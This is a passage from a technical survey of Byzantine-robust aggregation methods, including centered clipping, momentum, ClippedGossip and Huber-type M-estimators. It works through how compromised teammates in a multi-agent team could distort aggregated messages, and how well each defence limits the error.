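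A smaller experiment compared centered clipping with Safeguard, a method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that uses a worker's past gradients to decide whether to exclude it. Four of the ten workers were Byzantine. They behaved normally until a chosen moment, then sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10^8. Safeguard applied these false gradients once before excluding the attackers from the next round, and training did not recover. Centered clipping withstood the attack, even without averaging over time, because it limits each message in the round it arrives. A receiving agent that acts on each aggregate immediately needs this same-round protection.

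### Why momentum mattered

Clipping alone was not enough against subtle attacks. When the workers sent plain gradients, the "a little is enough" attack substantially reduced accuracy under every robust rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tested, including centered clipping. The false gradients in any one round were small enough to be mistaken for noise, but they always pushed the model in the same direction, so their effect accumulated over many rounds.

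Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every rule whose output does not change when senders swap places from round to round. With a large enough group, such a rule keeps an error of order δσ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and μ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Centered clipping is such a rule even when it starts from the previous aggregate, because that aggregate does not record who sent which message.

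Their remedy was worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new average = (1 − β) · current gradient + β · old average.

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Honest noise is independent from round to round and mostly cancels out, so after enough rounds the expected squared distance between two honest workers falls to about a tenth of its previous value. With β = 0.99 it falls to about a hundredth, but this takes hundreds of rounds. An attacker's steady push does not cancel out, and it becomes conspicuous once the honest vectors are close together. The aggregation error also shrinks, because its bound is proportional to ρ². In the CIFAR-10 experiments, momentum generally improved all the rules, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that combining momentum with any aggregator that meets their definition of robust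 converges.

A message that a teammate sends for immediate use has no such averaging unless the designer adds it. The receiver would have to do the averaging, since a compromised teammate can send anything instead of an honest average. The receiver would also have to identify each message's sender and keep a separate running average for each one.

Averaging would also delay urgent messages. Suppose an honest car has been sending (5,0) for a long time, then notices an obstacle and switches to (−20,0). With β = 0.9, its running average is (2.5,0) after the first warning and (0.25,0) after the second. The first coordinate becomes negative only after the third, so the receiver would learn of the obstacle two time steps late, even without clipping.

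Averaging over time is also less certain to help with messages than with gradients in training. Gradients are noisy estimates of a quantity that changes slowly, so their average over time is more accurate than any one of them. When a policy's messages change from one step to the next, the reason is often that the sender has observed something new. Averaging also does not remove lasting differences between honest senders. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that when honest workers have different data, part of the error caused by Byzantine workers remains however long training continues.

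Dong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for online learning, in which a system makes each decision before learning its loss. This is closer to what an agent does. They measure regret, the total extra loss compared with the best fixed decision in hindsight. If the losses of honest participants are independent draws from one distribution, robust aggregation with momentum makes regret grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average extra loss per step tends to zero. If the environment can choose the losses adversarially, they prove only a bound that grows in proportion to the number of steps, for robust aggregation without momentum. They also give an example with three participants, one of them Byzantine, in which regret grows that fast.

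## Which reference point a receiving agent can use

A good reference point lies close to the honest mean, and compromised teammates have little control over it. For a single pass of centered clipping, Shi and colleagues require the squared distance from the reference point to the honest mean to be no larger than the average squared distance from the honest messages to that mean. In the five-car example, each honest message is 1 away from the honest mean, (4,0), so the reference point must also lie within 1 of it. The previous aggregate, (3.5,0), meets this condition, but the origin does not.

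The choice of reference point matters most when the clipping radius is small. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that, with a fixed number of passes, centered clipping returns its starting point as the radius goes to zero.

| Reference point | What the receiver stores | When it is close to the honest mean | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous aggregate | One vector | Messages change slowly | All earlier senders, within limits |
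| Median of the current messages | Nothing | Most senders are honest and their messages form one cluster | All current senders |
| Receiver's own vector | Nothing extra | The receiver's role and observations resemble its teammates' | No current sender |
| Each sender's last accepted message | One vector per sender | Applies to each sender separately: its own messages change slowly | Only that sender |
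| Prediction from the receiver's observation | A trained network | The receiver can guess what its teammates observe | No sender directly |

### The previous aggregate

The previous aggregate is a suitable reference point in distributed training, where the mean of the honest messages moves slowly from one round to the next. It can be a poor one for an agent, because the agent's observations can change completely in one time step.

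The earlier bound of (k/n) · (d + τ) shows how much change this reference point can handle. Suppose the honest mean moves by at most s per time step. If the last aggregate had an error of e, the reference point is now at most e + s from the honest mean, and the new error is at most (k/n) · (e + s + τ). Over many time steps this bound settles at

k · (s + τ)/(n − k),

as long as the pass shortens no honest message. With one compromised car among five, τ = 1.5 and s = 0.1, the error stays at or below 0.4. But s = 0.1 is also the fastest change for which the calculation is certain to hold. The reference point can then be 0.5 from the honest mean and an honest message 1 further away, which uses up the whole radius.

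When the messages change faster, the aggregate lags even if every teammate is honest. Suppose the reference point is (4,0) and all five cars, all honest, notice an obstacle and send (−6,0). The clipping pass shortens every deviation from 10 to 1.5, so the aggregate moves to (2.5,0), then to (1,0) and (−0.5,0) in the next two time steps. The receiver therefore brakes two time steps later than it would have with the plain mean. The aggregate reaches (−6,0) at the seventh time step. In general, when all the messages are the same, the aggregate takes D/τ time steps, rounded up, to cover a jump of length D.

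If the messages keep moving in one direction by more than τ per time step, the aggregate falls further behind at each step. For example, if the messages move by 2 per time step and τ = 1.5, the gap grows by 0.5 each step and reaches 10 after 20 steps, even though the whole team agrees.

Making several passes per time step reduces the lag, because L passes can move the reference point by up to Lτ. Seven passes would have covered the jump to (−6,0) in one time step. The receiver needs a different reference point for the first time step of an episode, when there is no previous aggregate. The previous aggregate may also be a poor reference point when other teammates come into radio range.

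### A median of the current messages

A median follows an abrupt change immediately, because the receiver computes it from the messages that have just arrived. When all five cars send (−6,0), the median is (−6,0).

In the original example, the first coordinates are −20, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with median 4, and the second coordinates have median 0. The coordinate-wise median is (4,0), which happens to equal the honest mean. One pass from there with τ = 1.5 gives (3.7,0). The error is 0.3, the smallest value of the bound for one attacker among five, because d is zero. Compromised senders can shift this median, but while they are a minority they cannot push any coordinate outside the range of the honest values. When three of them send (−20,0) alongside the four honest cars, the median is (3,0), but when four do, it is (−8.5,0), which is outside that range.

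However, a median can be far from the mean even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues report this problem and include the example of a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for values of at least 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, and adding more honest senders does not close the gap.

A pass of centered clipping corrects such an error only if the radius τ is large enough. Suppose three honest senders send 1 and two send −1, so the mean is 0.2 and the median is 1. If the pass starts from the median with τ = 2, it shortens no deviations and returns 0.2. With τ = 0.5, it shortens the two deviations of −2 to −0.5 and returns 0.8. Messages could easily form two such groups at a junction, for example if the cars approaching from the north see a clear road and those from the east see a queue. The reference point then comes from the larger group, and with a small radius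 the smaller group can move the aggregate only a short way from it.

A receiver that uses the median of the current messages as its reference point cannot process each message as it arrives, because it needs all of them to compute the median. This median also lacks the statistical independence that the proof of Theorem IV requires.

### The receiver's own vector

The receiver knows one vector that no teammate sent: its own. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, use this as the reference point for training without a central server. Each worker holds its own copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours in a network. In ordinary gossip averaging, every worker repeatedly replaces its vector with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' vectors. ClippedGossip shortens the differences first:

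new x_i = sum over all j of W_ij · (x_i + clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)).

Here x_i is worker i's vector, and W_ij is the weight worker i gives to worker j. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and two honest workers give each other equal weight. In the term for the worker's own vector, the difference is zero. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) describes the method as each worker projecting every vector it receives onto a ball centred on its own vector.

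*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says that implementations of centered clipping without a server typically start from the agent's own model because it is generally a good first estimate. It also notes that a clipping radius of zero would then block all communication. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) combines clipping around a worker's own vector with randomly dropping links. On handwritten digits, this combination was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than a coordinate-wise trimmed mean under attacks designed to be hard to notice.

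Theorem I of the ClippedGossip paper describes one round. It begins with the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. With a suitable radius, the new average squared distance from that old mean is at most the original one multiplied by

(1 − γ + c√δ)².

The spectral gap γ measures how well the honest part of the network is connected. It is 0 if that part is split in two and 1 if every honest worker is connected to every other. The share δ is the largest total weight that any honest worker gives to Byzantine neighbours, and c is a constant. The theorem also shows that the squared shift of the honest mean in the round is at most c²δ times the original average squared distance.

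If the honest workers already agree, they stay in agreement whatever the Byzantine workers send. If there are no Byzantine workers, the result is as good as the standard one for gossip averaging. In a fully connected network, the rule meets Karimireddy and colleagues' definition of a robust aggregator. But if γ is smaller than c√δ, the theorem does not guarantee that a round brings the workers closer together.

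No other rule could remove this dependence on the network. He et al. prove it with two groups of equal size, A and B, joined by a single link, and one Byzantine worker with one link to each group. Everyone in A holds the value 0. In the first case, everyone in B also holds 0, and the Byzantine worker imitates a group like B whose members all hold 1. In the second case, everyone in B holds 1, and the Byzantine worker imitates a group whose members all hold 0. Group A receives the same information in both cases, but the true average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. However large the groups are, A's answer must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

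### Two groups joined by one link

He and colleagues also tested, without attackers, what happens to information that has to pass through a single link. They used one link to join two fully connected groups of ten workers. One group had only images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other only images of 5 to 9, so neither could learn all ten digits alone.

With the geometric median, the trimmed mean and MOZI, the averaged model of the first group stayed near 50% accuracy. MOZI keeps the neighbours' models closest to the worker's own, then discards those that do worse than the worker's model on a sample of the worker's data. All three rules treated the one vector from the other group as an outlier, because it was very different from the local vectors and outnumbered by them. ClippedGossip did about as well as ordinary gossip averaging, which is the best result possible without attackers.

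Two changes meant to help the other rules had limited success. Averaging the incoming vectors in random pairs before applying the rule raised the trimmed mean above 50%, but still below ClippedGossip. This averaging improved the geometric median by only one percentage point and barely changed MOZI. Adding a second random link between the groups left all three at about 50%. They all did better than that only when both changes were used together.

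A similar failure occurred on the CIFAR-10 photographs even when both groups had the same kind of data. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the averaged model of each group was more than 80% accurate, but the averaged model of all 20 workers was less than 30% accurate. Each group had settled on a different solution. With ClippedGossip, the averaged model of all the workers was at least as good as that of each group.

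The result supports clipping over discarding when one teammate has information that the others lack. But ClippedGossip needed many rounds to succeed. If the worker at the link gave equal weight to itself and its ten neighbours, the other group could move its vector by at most τ/11 in a round. These steps added up over the experiment's 900 rounds, but an agent that must act on a teammate's message at once can be moved by only one such step.

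A further experiment shows the advantage of using a worker's own vector, which attackers cannot supply, as the reference point. Five honest workers formed a ring, and each also had two Byzantine neighbours, so three of the five vectors available to each worker, including its own, were honest. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. When He and colleagues gave one worker a third Byzantine neighbour, so that half of its six vectors were false, both rules failed every time, and the damage spread to the whole ring. ClippedGossip, with a radius of 0.1, still worked. All the honest workers had the same kind of data, which made their own vectors unusually good reference points.

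### How many compromised neighbours are too many

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, generalise ClippedGossip. In their framework, each worker computes the differences between its own vector and its neighbours', combines these differences with a robust rule F, and subtracts the result:

new x_i = x_i − η · F(differences x_i − x_j, with their weights).

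The step size η controls how far the worker moves in one round. F replaces an ordinary weighted sum and can, for example, clip each difference before adding them. Applying a robust rule directly to the neighbours' vectors would give a biased answer in a sparse network, because a worker's neighbours may not be representative of the other workers.

The error of F is the distance between its output and the weighted sum of the honest differences. The condition on F requires the squared error to be at most q · b times the weighted sum of the squared lengths of those differences. The constant q describes the quality of the rule, and b is the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest worker. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours around any honest worker.

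The other quantity is the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest part of the network. It is the second smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the links, and it is zero when the network falls into separate parts. If 2qb is less than μ and η is small enough, one round multiplies the average squared distance from the original honest mean by at most

1 − η · (μ − 2qb).

In a fully connected network with links of weight 1, μ equals the number of honest members. The best possible constant, q = 1, then allows just under a third of the members to be Byzantine, but the known rules that achieve it require knowing which members are honest. Gaucher and colleagues also give a practical rule with q = 2, which recomputes its radius from the current differences. This rule requires μ to exceed 4b, so fewer than a fifth of the members can be Byzantine.

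This is a better guarantee for a small team than Theorem IV, which allows at most one compromised sender in ten. The five cars and the receiver make a fully connected team of six, with five honest members and one compromised, so μ = 5 and 4b = 4, and the condition narrowly holds. With the largest permitted step, η = 1/5, the bound on the average squared distance falls to 0.8 of its original value in one round. In a team of twenty with one compromised member, it falls to about 0.21.

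The benefit of further rounds is less clear. The honest vectors keep moving closer together, but the attackers can shift the honest mean in every round, and these shifts add up. For the team of six, the guarantee allows the mean to move by about 1.7 times the initial spread (the root-mean-square distance of the honest vectors from their mean) after two rounds, and by about 8.9 times after unlimited rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual shift may be much smaller. They are still a reason for caution with multi-round designs like CommNet, because agents that agree with each other may all be wrong.

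Gaucher and colleagues also prove that, for every algorithm, whenever 2b is at least the guaranteed minimum for μ, there is a network matching both values where the algorithm fails to improve the honest estimates. This holds however many honest neighbours each worker has. No guarantee based only on b and μ can therefore go further, although the algorithm may still work on some of these networks. Two groups of ten joined by one link have a μ of at most 0.2, so one Byzantine neighbour with a link of weight 1 is well beyond the limit.

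El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) object in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* that such guarantees depend on where the attackers are, because μ describes the network that remains without them. They add that a network with b attackers must stay connected after losing almost any 2b members, which is hard to arrange in a large network. In their alternative, each worker requests vectors from a new random set of workers every round, so attackers cannot choose whom to surround. Agents that can only reach neighbours within radio range cannot sample this way, and a compromised robot may be able to choose its position.

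### A receiver with a different role

In gossip training, a worker's own vector is a sensible reference point because all the honest workers are trying to reach the same model, so their vectors should become more alike. Teammates' messages have no such tendency, and agents with different roles may keep sending very different vectors.

Suppose the receiver is a traffic controller whose own vector is (10,0), while the honest cars again send (4,1), (4,−1), (5,0) and (3,0), and the attacker sends (−20,0). The receiver clips each message's deviation from its own vector to a length of at most τ = 1.5, then averages the five results. The deviation of (4,1) is (−6,1), which has length 6.08 and is shortened to (−1.48,0.25). The deviation of (4,−1) becomes (−1.48,−0.25), and the other three become (−1.5,0). The average deviation is (−1.49,0), so the aggregate is about (8.51,0), which is 4.51 from the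 honest mean of (4,0).

The receiver has clipped every message, so the attacker influences the aggregate as much as each honest teammate does, and its (−20,0) has exactly the same effect as the honest (3,0). The large error hardly depends on the attack, since the aggregate would still have been about (8.51,0) without the fifth message. The error comes from a reference point so far away that the receiver learns little except the direction in which its teammates lie. If the attacker sends (40,0) instead, its deviation cancels that of an honest car, and the aggregate is (9.11,0).

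A larger radius gives more influence to teammates' messages but also to the attacker's. The radius τ must be at least 7 to leave all the honest messages unchanged, because (3,0) is 7 away from (10,0). At τ = 7, an attacker on the far side can move the aggregate to (6.6,0), an error of 2.6, which is worse than the 1.8 of norm clipping at radius 5. With τ = 1.5, six passes instead of one would bring the aggregate to (3.65,0), but after six passes the choice of starting point hardly matters.

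The framework of Gaucher and colleagues also depends on the receiver's own vector. Its error bound grows with the sum of the squared distances from that vector to the honest ones, which is 148 for a receiver at (10,0) and 4 for one at (4,0). With q = 2 and one attacker, the permitted error in the sum of the differences is 17.2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Gossip aims at a mean that includes the receiver's own vector. For the receiver at (10,0) this mean is (5.2,0), but a policy trained on the average of its teammates' messages should receive (4,0).

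The receiver's own vector is most useful in teams whose members share a network and a role. Even then, attackers can influence the vector once the receiver uses any messages to compute it.

### Each sender's last accepted message

The receiver can allow for different roles by giving every sender a separate reference point. For sender i, it stores a_i, the last vector that it accepted from that sender, and updates it to

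a_i + clip(m_i − a_i, τ).

The aggregate is then the average of the accepted vectors. This limits how quickly each sender can change its message, but not how much the senders can differ from each other.

Suppose the fifth teammate is an honest scout that always sends (10,0), so the mean of all five messages is (5.2,0). Centered clipping with a common reference point and τ = 1.5 settles at (4.375,0), because it shortens the scout's deviation at every time step. With separate reference points, the receiver clips nothing and gets (5.2,0).

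The weakness is that a compromised sender controls its own reference point. Suppose the fifth car has been sending (4,0) when an attacker takes it over. If it now sends (−20,0) at every time step, the accepted vector moves 1.5 to the left each time. After 14 time steps it is (−17,0), the aggregate is (−0.2,0), and the receiver brakes. By sending larger vectors, the attacker can move the accepted vector any distance. With a common reference point and many passes, the attacker could never have moved the aggregate below (3.625,0). The receiver needs a second limit, such as norm clipping at a larger radius, to stop the accepted vectors from drifting indefinitely. An honest warning of (−20,0) would also take just as long as the false one to make the receiver brake.

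This method, like a running average for each sender, works only if the receiver knows who sent each message. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent a sender from posing as someone else or as several senders. Every receiver must also keep its own set of accepted vectors.

### A prediction from the receiver's own observation

The receiver could also use a trained network to predict the honest mean from what it observes. The designer would first train the team, then record runs without attackers, and fit the network to the average of the messages each receiver got. This solves the problem of roles, since the traffic controller at (10,0) can learn that the cars usually send something near (4,0). If the prediction depends only on the current observation, no message can alter it. A compromised teammate can still influence it by changing what the receiver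 sees, for example by driving into view.

A prediction is most accurate when the messages add little to what the receiver already knows, and it is likely to be wrong when a teammate reports something the receiver cannot see. Suppose the network predicts (4,0) on a clear road, but all five honest cars have seen an obstacle around the corner and send (−6,0). With τ = 1.5 and one pass, the aggregate is (2.5,0). If the receiver had used its previous aggregate as the reference point, the aggregate would have reached (−6,0) within seven time steps. The prediction stays at (4,0) until the obstacle comes into the receiver's own view, so the aggregate stays at (2.5,0) until then.

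Researchers do not appear to have tested either a sender's last accepted message or a prediction of this kind as a reference point for clipping messages between agents. A designer can at least estimate before deployment how far a prediction is likely to be from the honest mean, by comparing the network's output with recorded messages from runs it was not trained on. Those runs would have to include the rare situations in which communication matters most, such as when a teammate sends a warning, because the error can be very large in those situations even if the average error is small.

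## Huber-type M-estimators: giving distant messages less weight

If a receiver repeats the centered clipping pass on the same messages until the result stops changing, the result usually depends only on the messages and the clipping radius τ, not on the starting point. This result is a Huber-type M-estimate, and a more direct method usually computes it in fewer steps.

An M-estimator (short for "maximum-likelihood-type estimator") uses a loss function ρ, which assigns a penalty to each distance. For a candidate aggregate s, the receiver computes the residual m_i − s of every message, applies ρ to its length, and adds up the penalties. The estimate is the s with the smallest total:

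minimise over s: sum over all i of ρ(‖m_i − s‖).

With ρ(r) = r²/2 the estimate is the mean, and with ρ(r) = r it is the geometric median. The Huber loss joins the two at a threshold τ:

- ρ(r) = r²/2 if r ≤ τ
- ρ(r) = τ·r − τ²/2 if r > τ

At r = τ both formulas have the value τ²/2 and the slope τ, so the curve has no jump or corner.

*Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1964; reprinted 1992) studies how to estimate the centre of a set of numbers when most come from a normal distribution and a small fraction from an unknown one. Its estimators lie between the mean and the median, and are asymptotically the most robust of all translation-equivariant rules, by the paper's definition of robustness. The result covers single numbers and assumes that the contamination does not react to the honest data as an attacker would. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated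 Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) extends the loss to vectors by applying it to the length of the residual, as in the formula above.

### Between the mean and the geometric median

In the five-car example, the honest messages are (4,1), (4,−1), (5,0) and (3,0), and the attacker sends (−20,0). The total squared loss is 290 at the honest mean, (4,0), and 232 at the plain mean, (−0.8,0). The total is higher at the honest mean because the attacker's message contributes 288 there. With the Huber loss and τ = 1.5, the total is 36.9 at the honest mean and 52.3 at the plain mean. The smallest total, 36.6, is at (3.625,0).

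The Huber estimate equals the mean when τ is at least the distance from the mean to the farthest message, because every residual then falls in the quadratic part of the loss. In the example, any τ of 19.2 or more gives (−0.8, 0).

When τ is very small, almost every residual falls in the linear part. The total loss is then τ times the sum of the distances, minus a constant, so the estimate approaches the geometric median. In the example, it equals the geometric median, (3.42,0), for every τ up to 0.42. The error there is 0.58, compared with 0.375 at τ = 1.5 and 1.25 at τ = 5, so a smaller threshold is not always safer. At the geometric median, every message has equal influence, including the attacker's.

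### The reweighting algorithm

The slope of the Huber loss at distance r is min(r, τ). Each message therefore pulls the estimate towards itself with a strength equal to its distance, up to a maximum of τ. At the minimum, the pulls cancel:

sum over all i of w_i · (m_i − s) = 0, where w_i = min(1, τ/‖m_i − s‖).

Solving for s gives a weighted mean:

s = (sum of w_i · m_i) / (sum of w_i).

A message within τ of the estimate has weight 1, and one at a distance of 10τ has weight 0.1. Since the weights depend on s, the receiver has to find both together:

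1. Choose a starting point s.
2. Compute the weight of every message from its distance to s.
3. Replace s with the weighted mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until s hardly changes.

Zhao, Yu and Wan adapted this procedure from Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median, which uses the weights 1/‖m_i − s‖. Those weights become infinite if s equals one of the messages, so the adapted procedure caps each weight at 1.

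Suppose the five-car receiver starts from (3.5,0) with τ = 1.5. The honest messages all have weight 1. The attacker's message is 23.5 away and has weight 1.5/23.5, or about 0.064. The first coordinate of the weighted mean is (16 − 1.277)/4.064 = 3.623, so one step gives (3.623,0). A second step gives a point within 0.0001 of (3.625,0).

The procedure also recovers quickly from a poor start. From (0,0), the first three steps give (2.75,0), (3.47,0) and (3.62,0), whereas centered clipping needed seven passes to reach (3.62,0). The computation per step is proportional to the number of messages times the number of coordinates in each message. Zhao and colleagues report fast convergence in almost all practical cases but say that theory does not guarantee it in general.

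### Why repeated centered clipping gives the same estimate

Dividing the total Huber loss by n gives the average loss. Its gradient at s is

−(1/n) · (sum over all i of w_i · (m_i − s)).

Gradient descent lowers a loss by subtracting the gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the current point. With a step size of 1, a step from s gives s plus the average of the vectors w_i · (m_i − s). Each vector is a message's deviation from s, shortened to a length of at most τ, so the step is the same as one pass of centered clipping with reference point s.

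A step size of 1 is small enough for the passes to converge. Cutting two vectors to a maximum length of τ never moves them further apart, so the gradient changes by at most the distance s moves. The Huber loss is also convex, so any local minimum is a global one. By standard results on gradient descent, no pass raises the loss, and repeated passes converge to a minimum.

A reweighting step moves in the same direction as a clipping pass but goes further, because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the example, n = 5 and the weights computed at (3.5,0) add up to 4.064, so the reweighting step is 5/4.064 = 1.23 times as long as the clipping pass, which reaches (3.6,0).

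Centered clipping matches the Huber estimate only once its repeated passes have converged. A single pass can move the aggregate by at most τ, but a receiver that computes the full Huber estimate loses that limit. In the earlier team, which had four honest cars and four compromised cars that all sent (−20,0), three passes from (3.5,0) moved the aggregate only to (2.46,0). The Huber estimate of the same eight messages is about (−18.5,0), which repeated passes would take thousands of steps to reach.

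### The largest error an attacker can cause

Suppose the estimate s is close enough to the honest messages that none of them is more than τ away. Their pulls then add up to n − k times the vector from s to the honest mean. Each compromised message pulls with a strength of at most τ, so all k together pull with at most kτ. Because the pulls cancel at the estimate, its distance from the honest mean is at most

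kτ/(n − k).

In the example this is 1.5/4 = 0.375, which is exactly the error of (3.625,0).

The same limit applies if all honest messages are identical and the attackers are a minority. If the estimate were more than τ away from the honest messages, those messages would pull it back with a total strength of (n − k)τ, while the attackers could pull it the other way with at most kτ, which is less.

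The error can be larger than the formula gives when some honest messages lie beyond the threshold. If a second attacker joins the five cars and also sends (−20,0), the formula gives an error of 0.75. The actual estimate is (3.17,0), an error of 0.83, because the honest message (5,0) is more than 1.5 away from it and so gets less weight. With three attackers among seven cars, the formula gives 1.125 but the actual error is 1.5.

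The estimate nevertheless stays within a finite distance of the honest messages as long as the attackers are a minority. If it were far away, the honest messages would all pull it in nearly the same direction, and their total pull would be almost (n − k)τ, which is more than the kτ that the k attackers can reach. The Huber estimate therefore has the same breakdown point as the median.

### Losses that ignore distant messages

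Under the Huber loss, a very distant message still pulls on the estimate with strength τ. Under redescending losses, the pull falls to zero with distance. Examples are the Tukey loss, the Welsch loss and the truncated quadratic, which equals r²/2 for distances r up to τ and τ²/2 beyond. The receiver can use the same reweighting algorithm for all of these losses, changing only the weights.

| Loss | Weight of a message at distance r | Pull of a very distant message |
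|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Huber | min(1, τ/r) | τ |
| Distance (geometric median) | 1/r | 1 |
| Welsch | exp(−r²/(2τ²)) | Close to 0 |
| Tukey | (1 − r²/τ²)² up to τ, then 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 up to τ, then 0 | 0 |

With the truncated quadratic and τ = 1.5, a receiver starting from (3.5,0) gives all four honest messages weight 1 and the attacker's message weight 0, so its estimate is the honest mean, (4,0). But if the message at (−20,0) were instead an honest warning, it would still have no effect, whereas the Huber estimate would move slightly towards it.

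These losses are not convex, so they can have several local minima, and the starting point determines which one the receiver finds. In the example, the total truncated-quadratic loss has local minima at (4,0), where it is 3.125, and at the attacker's message, (−20,0), where it is 4.5. A receiver that starts at (−19,0) ends at (−20,0). One that starts at (0,0) never moves, because every message is more than 1.5 away and has weight 0. The plain mean, (−0.8,0), is a bad starting point for the same reason.

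This is a serious weakness for a receiver that starts from its previous aggregate. In the earlier example where all five honest cars suddenly send the warning (−6,0), centered clipping catches up from (4,0) within seven time steps. The truncated quadratic gives all five messages weight 0 and stays at (4,0) as long as the cars keep sending the warning. Starting from the coordinate-wise median of the current messages avoids this.

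An attacker who knows the threshold can also send a message just inside it. If the receiver starts from (3.5,0) and the attacker sends (2.13,0), the message is less than 1.5 away and gets full weight. The estimate settles at (3.63,0), almost the same as the Huber estimate when the attacker sends (−20,0). Redescending losses therefore protect against distant false messages but not against false messages that resemble honest ones.

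### The Huber aggregator in federated learning

Zhao and colleagues designed their rule for a server that combines gradients from many clients. Their main analysis assumes that all training samples are independent draws from one distribution and that very large deviations of a sample's gradient are rare. Suppose each client has b samples, there are N samples in total, the gradient has d coordinates, and a fraction δ of the clients is Byzantine. For a loss that curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and with probability at least 1 − p, the distance between the trained model and the best one eventually falls to at most a constant times

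(δ/√(b·(1 − 2δ)) + 1/√N) · √(d · ln(N/p)).

Without attackers, the first term disappears and the remaining error is the error expected from pooling all N samples. With attackers, the error falls as each client collects more data, because the honest gradients move closer together. The factor 1/√(1 − 2δ) is 1.29 when 20% of the clients are Byzantine and 2.24 when 40% are. For the trimmed mean, the factor is 1/(1 − 2δ), which is 1.67 at 20% and 5 at 40%. The dependence on δ is close to the best possible, but the dependence on d is not optimal. The server does not need to know δ to set the threshold.

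When clients have different data, the bound gains a term proportional to δ, d, and how much the clients' expected gradients differ. This term does not shrink as the clients collect more data. This case is closer to a team of agents, whose messages differ because the agents observe different things. A single message also has no sample count that a designer could increase to bring honest teammates into agreement.

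The experiments used 500 clients. In the first, the server fitted a linear model with 50 coefficients to 10,000 samples, using a threshold of 1, with 20% of the clients Byzantine. The second used images of handwritten digits and a threshold of 0.2, with 20% and then 40% Byzantine clients. One of the four attacks was aimed specifically at the Huber rule. Each attacker shifted every coordinate of its honest gradient by τ/√d in the harmful direction, so the gradient moved by a distance of exactly τ.

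The Huber rule performed well against all four attacks, while Krum failed against the one designed for it. On the digits, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean were only slightly worse than the Huber rule when 20% of clients were Byzantine, but much worse against two of the attacks when 40% were. Zhao and colleagues gave the competing rules the exact number of attackers, which a real server would not know. The Huber rule kept its advantage in a regression test where the true coefficients differed slightly between clients.

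A team of agents is much smaller than 500 clients. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) "compared the same aggregator with a new rule, using five to seven clients, two of them Byzantine. The table gives F1 scores for five clients training a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and accounts for unequal class sizes.

| Attack | Plain average | Centered clipping | Geometric median | Huber |
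|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Greatly enlarged updates | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Honest mean reversed | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| False labels | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Copies of one honest client | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| "A little is enough" | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Each parameter pushed the wrong way | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Strength recomputed every round | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

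Huber was the best of these four rules against long or reversed updates, but it collapsed against three of the attacks. It averaged 0.51 over all conditions, compared with 0.46 for centered clipping and 0.78 for FedSECA. With the same radius and enough passes, centered clipping and Huber would give the same result, so their differences probably come from how the experimenters configured them.

Copying an honest client did more harm with the Huber rule than with no defence. If both attackers copy one of the three honest clients, three of the five vectors are identical, and the geometric median is that vector. A Huber rule with a small threshold gives a similar result. Compromised teammates could do the same by repeating the message of an honest agent that sees nothing unusual. Another agent's warning would then get little weight.

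On satellite images, with seven clients and a pre-trained network, Huber averaged 0.88 and centered clipping 0.62. On images of skin lesions from six groups of patients, Huber scored 0.67 without any attack, while the plain average and centered clipping both scored 0.77. The data differed between hospitals, so an honest client's update could easily be an outlier.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Benjamin and colleagues combined eight updates of 11.2 million parameters each on an ordinary processor in 2.0 seconds with Huber, 2.2 with centered clipping and 0.35 with plain averaging. Messages between agents usually have far fewer coordinates.

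### The truncated-quadratic rule

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, argue that the constant pull of distant messages is the main weakness of both Huber and centered clipping. They first state that the two rules are equivalent and share a guarantee that covers any minority of attackers. The squared error is at most

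4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

times the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. For one attacker among five, the factor is 4, so the guarantee permits an error of 2 in the example. This is much more informative than Theorem IV, which does not cover that case. But the guarantee requires a radius that depends on the honest mean and on the spread of the honest vectors, so in practice the receiver has to estimate both.

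They then show that when the attackers all send distant vectors in the same direction, the squared error that remains is δ/(1 − 2δ) times the average squared distance just mentioned. With δ = 0.2 this factor is 1/3, so the error in the five-car example is 0.58. The expression kτ/(n − k) gives the same error, because the radius required by the theorem settles at 2.31 in this example, and 2.31/4 is 0.58. The error grows with the number of attackers and with the differences between honest senders.

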